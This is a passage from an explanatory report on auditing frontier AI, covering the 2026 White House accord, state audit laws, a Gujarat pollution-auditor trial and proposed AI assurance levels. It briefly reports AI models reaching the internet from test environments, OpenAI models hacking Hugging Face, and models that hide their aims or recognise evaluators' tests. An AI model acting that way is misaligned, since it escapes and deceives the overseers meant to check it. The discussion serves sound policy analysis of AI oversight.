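The accord creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*), so the head of one of the companies to be audited seems to have written the terms of the audit. Companies often write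 their own voluntary codes, and they may be readier to keep promises they wrote themselves, but they have little reason to write demanding ones.

In October the administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. But it has told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, but it has some reason to comply, because the administration has other ways to hurt companies that annoy it. In June the administration had applied export controls to Anthropic's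 Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, as the Center for American Progress recounts.

### What "operating as intended" covers

Only the first layer deals with the models themselves. The other three are control of control, since the internal team and the outside auditor both check the controls, and the board committee reads their reports.

Testing a control can still be useful when the control is closely tied to the hazard. An auditor who tried to reach the internet from inside a test environment, as Claude models had done before the accord, would test a control and also learn directly whether a model could get out.

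Controls can operate as "intended" and still miss a serious incident. Suppose a company's standard requires software to read one in ten of its AI agents' sessions and staff to look at every alert within a day. An auditor confirms the one-in-ten rate, samples 50 alerts and finds that staff looked at all of them in time. The controls are operating as intended, but if an agent breaks into somebody else's system during a single session, there is a 90% chance that the software never reads that session.

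A stricter auditor could read the same words differently. The monitoring is meant to catch break-ins, so the auditor could simulate 100 of them and count how many the company notices. With this software, the company would notice about ten at best, and the auditor could reasonably report that the monitoring does not do what anyone would intend. The accord permits either audit. American rules on auditing financial controls are clearer because they require the auditor to test both whether a control is well designed and whether it operates as designed.

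Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex. Power gave a similar explanation for why auditors of hospitals and schools ended up checking systems. Under the alternative term "evaluator", a company could at least hire someone to test the models.

### Deadlines without an end date

The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They apply to the same signatories, except that Musk's SpaceX is listed in place of xAI.

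| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

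The order is odd because an audit needs stated criteria, yet the companies can hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor that starts in December might be asked to help write the standards, and would then be judging controls it had helped design.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and its board committee could hold its January meeting before the auditor had found anything. An audit that takes a year may also describe models the company has already replaced.

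Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord also does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai also warns that if major risks fall outside the agreed scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, which is another example of the expectation gap. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the accord.

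Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The third and fourth layers send the auditor's findings to the board, but none of the four commitments includes a duty to publish them, a gap that matters especially to people outside the companies.

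The industry may fill these gaps itself. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and Clayton may let them create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. American accounting firms had a similar arrangement until 2002, when they largely policed audit quality by reviewing one another's work. Congress replaced it with the PCAOB after Enron. A self-regulatory body for AI could draw on people who understand the models, which few public agencies can do, but its members would also set the terms on which outsiders may fail them.

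### Three states, three parts of a system

State legislators have taken a different approach and enacted laws. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes four acts from 2026. The Coalition campaigns for third-party audits and advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills.

| Act | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, with rules on access to the results, keeping them and publishing them |
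| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Has a legislative commission study how to license AI auditors and recommend a bill |

Illinois requires audits, while California and Virginia are working out who should be allowed to conduct them. For now, only the Illinois act resembles the accord's third layer, and it goes further in two respects. Developers must obtain the audit whether or not they feel morally bound to, and this could include companies that never signed the accord. The act also addresses publication, but the usefulness of what is published will depend on how much developers may redact, since Anthropic's redactions removed most of what METR's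 team found most informative in November.

SB 315 also requires each developer to write and publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, and to update it every year. The framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces those risks, secures its models and governs itself. The Transparency Coalition expects auditors to look inside a company's systems and verify that it follows its safety protocols and the law. If that is all they do, a company with a vague framework will find it easy to pass. If the framework set a measurable requirement, such as the share of planted attacks the company's monitoring must catch, the auditor could fail a company that didn't meet it.

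The timing of audits is another weakness. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model, but the outside audit happens once a year. A developer could therefore release and replace a model between two audits, with its own report as the only assurance about that model.

California's working groups will need a starting point, and the only generally recognised standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published in 2023. State legislators are using it as a baseline. The framework describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks, but does not set a level of danger at which a model fails. Standards that stay close to it would give auditors plenty of procedures to check, but would have the same weakness as British Standard 5750 and the first European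 standard for AI.

The ban on unregistered auditors could protect the public if the state can remove firms for bad work. The state could then keep out firms like the one in New York that announced that tools had "passed" without knowing the race or sex of most applicants. But the ban could also harm the public if "AI audit" is defined so broadly that it covers unpaid critics. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS was an outside test of an algorithm, and journalists should not need a state's permission to repeat it.

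Of the three states, Virginia has committed itself to the least. If the study goes to plan, its legislators should have a licensing bill to consider in early 2027. Congress could override all three states. It has tried before to pre-empt state rules on AI, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Evaluators who test the model, and evaluators who move in

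The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, focuses on testing the model instead of the controls. Companies sign it voluntarily, but they can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They then send the Commission's AI Office any reports from those evaluators, or explain why there are none.

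The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, a judgment the developer makes first. The second is when the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic because there are so few evaluators, but a developer that would rather not find one has little reason to search hard. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, a year before its chief executive reportedly drafted the White House accord.

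Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", proposed a stricter system in November 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves.

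Sacks seems right about costs, because Anthropic has already given a METR team "employee-like access" and would have less to change than its competitors. But the blocking power seems unlikely to favour Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models and would be among the first companies to face it. This design is also the only one of these that specifies how government could stop a developer after a bad finding. Under the accord, the company's own board decides how to respond to one.

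### Who would do the work

Six of the world's largest technology companies had four weeks to hire auditors for a kind of work that has barely begun. Accounting firms are one obvious choice because they have staff, insurance and rules on independence, and several already audit platforms under the Digital Services Act. The main reason to doubt their suitability is that, in those audits, they often declined to give any assurance about the algorithms.

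The accounting profession is trying to add technical skills. The AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC (a start-up that certifies AI agents) now offer a joint product. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security, with quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents. Regular retesting suits agents because they change quickly. But the product is meant for agents that businesses buy, and it may do little to show whether an unreleased model is hiding its aims.

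Specialist evaluators such as METR know much more about how models behave and less about running an audit. Desai thinks the work needs both kinds of expertise and that neither automatically qualifies somebody to assess every aspect of an AI system. It also remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and there is little agreement on what the key risks are or how they might arise.

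The two groups also face different doubts about their independence. The worry about accounting and certification firms is that they depend commercially on the client, who pays them, may buy other services from them, and can switch auditors the next year, as X did after its critical first audit. The Transparency Coalition thinks reputation keeps such firms honest, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But Power thought the collapse had made other firms more anxious to protect themselves.

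The argument over specialist evaluators is mostly about their beliefs and friendships. Many of these organisations exist because their founders and funders fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Opponents of regulation can suspect them of exaggerating the danger, while Gyges suspects METR of being too close to Anthropic to say no to it. Neither suspicion perfectly fits METR's reviews, in which it agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but criticised its evidence. Politics may still affect whom companies hire. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and a company that wants to please the White House may find an accounting firm a safer choice than evaluators who share Amodei's fears.

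Accounting firms can be wrong about controls. In December 2026 Nvidia, one of the accord's signatories, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that nobody should rely on its own sign-off on its controls or on that of its auditor, PwC (Linford 2026, *Nvidia's sign-offs give way to evidence anyone can check*). This is an awkward precedent for the accord's third layer, because PwC was working in a field with detailed standards and a regulator that inspects auditors. The financial system at least made the failure public, whereas the accord would not oblige a company to tell anyone if its AI auditor's opinion turned out to be worthless.

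### Did failure produce more auditing?

Power observed that the remedy after a scandal tends to be more auditing, and the accord appears to fit that pattern. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. Duball credits the Hugging Face hack with prompting the latest push for safety. Within months, six companies had promised layers of auditing.

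The sequence fits the states less well. The Transparency Coalition points out that state legislators had begun laying the foundations for third-party audits before the hack, so at least some of the demand came from people trying to prevent a failure. Auditing was also not the only response. In April Anthropic announced how capable its Mythos model was at hacking, and the export controls that followed in June restricted the models directly. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration agreed a voluntary framework for frontier models with the industry in August but kept it private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack.

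The AI companies' situation also differs from Enron's, because Enron already had an auditor when it failed. The AI companies had invited some outside reviews, but no federal law required one, so the accord fills a gap in oversight at least as much as it adds to existing checks.

Power's argument better explains why everyone could accept auditing as the remedy. People who disagree about a hazard find it much easier to accept a promise to check the controls than a decision about the hazard itself. Several of the companies' leaders had called for slower development, Trump opposed new federal legislation, and Congress could not agree on any. None of them had to give up their position to accept an audit. Sacks could present the accord as companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei and Zuckerberg could both call it a start.

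It is harder to tell whether the promised audits would have prevented the hack. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without the appropriate security checks. An auditor might have noticed the missing checks if the company's standards required them. Otherwise, the controls could have been operating as intended even without the checks.

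The board committee is a better safeguard against executives who ignore warnings, because it can overrule them. But it will learn of a warning only if the internal team or the auditor reports it, and the internal team works for the same executives. An evaluator who worked in the building all year, as Amodei proposes, would be more likely to hear the warning from the staff who raised it.

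## An experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

The companies that signed the White House accord will appoint their own auditors, as X did. A single case can't show how much this matters, because nobody knows what a differently hired auditor would have reported about the same company. Four economists tested this with a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They stopped some factories from choosing their own auditors, let others continue to do so, and then sent people to measure the pollution again.

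### Audits that nobody believed

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit, because government inspections had not enforced the pollution limits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system worked before the experiment. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

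The rules looked strict. Auditors needed degrees in relevant subjects and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost the case.

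This was a ritual, but not quite the kind Power described. The auditors' task was to measure pollution itself against a legal limit, not to check the plants' own control systems, which Power calls "control of control". The reports also can't have given much comfort, since plants, auditors and the regulator all considered them unreliable.

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that the researchers found eligible for these audits. A lottery assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

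Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised. The fee covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit, whatever the auditor reported.

The researchers also introduced back-checks, in which independent staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would choose. If each visit had an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who invented the readings for ten visits would have an 89% chance of facing at least one. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants, so they weren't competing for the auditors'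 work.

In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average fee stayed the same. Auditors earned nothing extra for finding more violations, a reward that might have tempted them to exaggerate.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that were still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. These readings show how honestly auditors reported under those rules.

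### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles, a harmful part of smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of this limit and 7% above it. In the back-checks, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit but the back-checks did not, which suggests false reporting. Honest readings could also have bunched there if plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, to save money on running filters, or if industry had persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants could barely meet. But then the back-checks would have bunched there too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor paid to protect a dirty plant has no reason to make a clean one look worse, so some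 auditors had probably written down a safe number to save the cost of measuring.

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit, but back-checks found that only 56% were. The researchers use this gap of 29 percentage points as their measure of false reporting. The percentages are shares of pollutant readings, not plants, and one plant could have several readings.

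The new rules cut this gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which left roughly 5% of readings falsely reported as within the limit. Auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. For suspended particles, they reported 39% of plants in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The same firms evidently did honest work when the rules rewarded it, so the trial did not simply attract more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The researchers compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that the share of readings it reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower under the new rules.

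### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' network, J-PAL, reports a 28% fall, but the researchers' own article does not include that figure.

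Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the result also came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the overall fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The extreme readings were probably genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

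More honest audits raised the share of readings within the legal limit by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The effect was probably small because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for minor violations. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. When they found a plant more than ten times over, it did so in over 70%. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an accurate report.

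This makes the fourth of the six questions, about what follows a bad finding, as important as the auditor's honesty. Facebook's civil rights auditors were honest, but nobody could shut the company down over what they found.

### Which change did the work?

The trial cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have tested each change separately and still got useful estimates. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money. If the colleges checked them but plants still did the hiring, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the samples.

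Two patterns suggest that the checks and bonuses mattered, although neither comes from a randomised comparison. When accuracy pay began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a decline. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after the colleges back-checked one of their plants.

The researchers estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive". They also warned that over a longer period the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors.

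Gujarat adopted part of the package across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator has a say. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, India's national audit rules of 2025 seek to protect independence by barring auditors from projects to which they or their firms have personal, financial or professional links. This ban would not have been enough in Gujarat, where an auditor with no past link to a plant could still hope for its business the next year.

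### More inspections, and stricter auditors

The same team ran a second trial alongside the first, using the regulator's own inspectors. According to J-PAL's summary, the trial covered 960 heavily polluting plants, and a lottery selected 481 of them for extra inspections at random times. This more than doubled the number of inspections. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the plants obeyed the limits only slightly more often. They blamed poor targeting, and estimated that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when a lottery did.

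More checking, the usual remedy after a scandal, may therefore achieve little if it goes to the wrong places. The two trials also show that randomness helps when assigning auditors, because plants cannot shop for a lenient one, but hurts when choosing which plants to check, because the regulator ignores what it knows about which are dirtiest.

Audits of working conditions provide evidence on a much larger scale, though of a weaker kind. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company had carried them out between 2004 and 2009 for brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers used child labour, paid the minimum wage or blocked the fire exits. An average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another:

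| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more courses in auditing | About one more violation |

Experienced teams also recorded more, although each further year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference, and neither did arriving unannounced.

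The effect of payment is in the same direction as in Gujarat but far smaller. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid had less power over its auditor than a plant in Gujarat did. The study also had no back-checks, so a team that recorded more violations may have been more accurate or just fussier. The company did not assign teams at random, although it said it chose them mainly by language and availability.

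Some findings are left out of audit reports. Auditors gave Human Rights Watch examples of requests to delete findings or to pass on the more serious ones only orally or by email. Power had predicted that auditors would come to share their honest opinions only in private. A clean report can also miss serious dangers. Short and colleagues recount that auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Karachi in 2012, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of people, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

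### Can anyone back-check an AI audit?

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a technician could return to the same chimney with the same equipment, at modest cost, and compare the result with a number in the law. Some properties of AI systems come close to this. A second tester with real applicants' records could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios, and would have exposed the New York audits built on random scores. The French researcher who sampled X's advertisements in effect back-checked FTI, which had passed the archive's contents. Other properties are much harder to measure twice, or even once:

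| Property | Could a second tester measure it again? | Is there a limit to compare it with? |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool's impact ratios | Yes, with the applicants' records | Only the four-fifths rule of thumb |
| Advertisements missing from a platform's archive | Yes, by sampling advertisements that users saw | Yes, none should be missing |
| How often a model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests | Yes, if the developer keeps the same version running | Usually only the developer's own target |
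| How much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon | Partly, through safer substitute tasks | No agreed one |
| A platform's effect on an election | No, because nobody can rerun the election | No |
| Whether a model has aims that it hides | No, since there is no accepted way to measure it once | No |

Back-checks can miss rare failures, even in properties that testers can measure. One sample is enough to show that a chimney is dirty if it is always dirty, but if a model gives dangerous instructions only rarely, a back-checker may easily see nothing wrong. An honest auditor and a dishonest one could then file the same report, and the back-checker would be unable to tell them apart.

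A firm limit would also make cheating easier to spot. If New York made 0.8 a pass mark, a cluster of published ratios just above 0.8 would be suspicious. As in Gujarat, someone would have to repeat the measurements to find out whether auditors had invented the figures or vendors had adjusted their tools until they barely passed.

Back-checks also test only whether the auditor reported what the instrument showed. The colleges used the same methods as the auditors, so any fault in those methods would have misled both. This is a serious weakness for AI audits, because a model that recognises one evaluator's test may well recognise the next one's. Both evaluators would then reach the same wrong answer, and a bonus for accuracy would reward them for it.

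Random assignment is also harder to apply to AI audits. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms doing similar work, whereas few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, and their skills differ. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor first has to learn a client's business, as METR's team did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. But the factory audits suggest that auditors who return to the same place record fewer problems.

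The central pool would be the easiest part to copy, since it works even if the hazard can't be measured. It would stop developers from using the fee to reward lenient auditors. But if nobody can repeat an auditor's measurements, there is no way to tell whether the pool has made audits more accurate.

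## Designs that would keep AI audits tied to hazards

A central pool removes one reason for an auditor to be lenient, but an independent auditor can still see too little, test the wrong thing or be ignored. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* for avoiding these failures at the companies that build the most capable models. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI and would gain from more demand for audits.

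Most designs for AI audits have not been tried. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits covering whole AI systems, found that over 66% were concepts or proposals, and that over half the documents gave the auditor no explicit role. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from other fields.

### Appointment, pay and dismissal

In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly under a package of reforms that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. Brundage and colleagues say that an AI auditor's fee should never depend on the audit's result. They don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on the result. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or business customers. They recommend none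 of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

An insurer has a good reason to want an accurate audit, since it pays if the auditor misses a danger. But it pays only for covered harms, up to a limit. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. A levy seems better suited to catastrophic risks, although the companies will lobby whoever runs the fund.

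The power to dismiss an auditor matters as much as the fee. If a fund appoints the auditor but the company can cut off the auditor's access, the company can still get rid of it. A fixed term during which only the appointing body can remove the auditor would help.

Audit firms in other fields often limit the share of their income that comes from any one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An auditor that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each, which exceeds either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

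Independence rules can also become a ritual if auditors sign a yearly declaration that nobody checks. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that New York's law gives auditors an incentive to be only as independent as the rules require, even if that isn't enough to protect the quality of the audit.

### How much the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions:

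| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's workings, samples of training logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
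| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and any staff member or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and the higher levels no earlier than 2027. The METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic had something close to level 2 access, though it studied only one question.

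An auditor who can only query a model sees little besides its answers. With deeper access, the auditor can examine the model's internal activity, train it further to bring out abilities it had not shown, or switch off its safeguards to learn what would happen if they failed. These methods may also help auditors assess models that recognise when they are being tested. But even at level 3, unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques could mislead the auditor.

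Wider access also guards against what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about the thing examined. For example, an auditor could correctly pass a public chatbot while staff use a riskier version with more permissions. A company could also protect its public service well but store the model's files carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

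The main drawback of giving auditors access is the risk of leaks. To reduce that risk, auditors can work on company premises or on monitored computers, and a company can show its most sensitive material to only part of the team. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps the model secret from the tester and the tests secret from the company, but only on small systems that were not in use.

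If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). This would improve on the audits of large platforms, where readers often learned nothing from a missing conclusion.

The levels could easily mislead the public. They describe how thoroughly the auditor looked, so a company could have a level 3 audit and fail it. If companies advertise the level as a grade, they will create a new expectation gap. Higher levels also give the auditor many more internal documents, and an auditor short of time may read those and do less testing.

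### Tests, and a verdict that can be "no"

Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to "audit what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant", which is close to Power's complaint about auditability. But they also want auditors to read documents and interview staff, because testing one model doesn't reveal what else the company is running. A sensible rule would be to use documents to decide what to test. For example, if a company writes that its model refuses to help with malware, the auditor can try to get the model to help with it.

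At level 2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they received is the one customers use. The second check would catch the kind of mistake made in the Nimrod safety case, which described a different aircraft from the one in service.

Tests become less useful once a company has seen the questions, because it can train its next model on them. An auditor who uses the same list every year will then record improving results from models that may be no safer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on test material. Auditors could hide markers in the material that would later reveal a broken promise. Brundage and colleagues also want skilled people to attack models without a fixed script. This finds new weaknesses, but a second tester can't easily repeat the attacks, so the auditor's work is harder to check.

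Auditors should write down what would count as failure before they begin, so that an audit can end in a clear one. If the auditor has decided that a safeguard fails when more than two attacks in 1,000 succeed, and five succeed, nobody can argue afterwards that five is a good result. The limit itself is open to argument because there are no generally accepted criteria for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures of success, which would at least keep companies from choosing measures they already meet. But auditors may choose different limits, and companies will look for an auditor whose limits are easiest to meet.

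They also expect companies to fix some problems before the auditor publishes. This is good for safety, but if the public record showed only passes, readers couldn't see how often companies had failed at first. The report should therefore list the original findings as well as the final ones. Readers could then tell an auditor who passes everyone from one whose clients had to make repairs.

### What a failure sets off

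Under the plan, an auditor's certificate would name the model version, the safeguards and how customers access the model. If the company gave the model a new tool, the certificate could lapse until somebody reviewed the change. That way, people would not be reassured by a yearly report on a system that had since changed.

Losing a certificate hurts a developer only if someone requires it. Brundage and colleagues would start with governments, which could refuse to buy unaudited AI for hospitals or defence, but they accept that some developers don't sell to governments. A legal power to stop the release of a dangerous model would be equivalent to the Gujarat regulator's power to close a polluting plant. Such a power would be harmful when the auditor is wrong, and it would give companies a strong reason to hide problems.

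There is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. If every small update suspended the certificate, companies might delay fixes that make a model safer. If only huge changes counted, the certificate would rarely lapse and would become another form of comfort.

### Re-testing the auditors

Suppose an oversight body re-tests a random fifth of all audit reports, and a re-test always exposes a false one. An auditor who files one false report has a 20% chance of being caught. An auditor who files five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵), or 41% if a re-test exposes a false report only half the time.

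Re-testing one audit in five works best on auditors who file many reports. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each had one audit a year, this would mean about one re-test a year. Re-testing part of every audit would be better, such as the two or three results that matter most to its conclusion. Repeating a fifth of all level 2 audits in full would add at least $200,000 to the average cost of a level 2 audit.

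Brundage and colleagues want this work done by a body like the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors. It would set standards, inspect audits, possibly by having a second auditor repeat them, and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argued that simply producing more standards could do harm, because standards multiply, conflict and go out of date. They proposed a permanent board to keep audit methods current. A board can be slow, and AI companies or audit firms may come to dominate it. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give people from outside both industries a substantial share of the seats.

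### What the inspection of financial auditors shows

PCAOB inspectors open the files of selected audits and ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. If not, they record a deficiency. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the share of inspected audits with one:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
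| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB picks most of the files for their risk and only some at random, so these figures are not failure rates for all audits. A deficiency also does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. But the figures show that inspectors can find many deficiencies even in a profession with detailed standards. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

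The improvement at the Big Four could mean that inspection works. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that the inspectors, or the people above them, have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The combined rate fell from 20% to 8%, while its earlier trend would have brought it to between 14% and 17%. The article puts the odds that chance explains the drop at one in 14,000.

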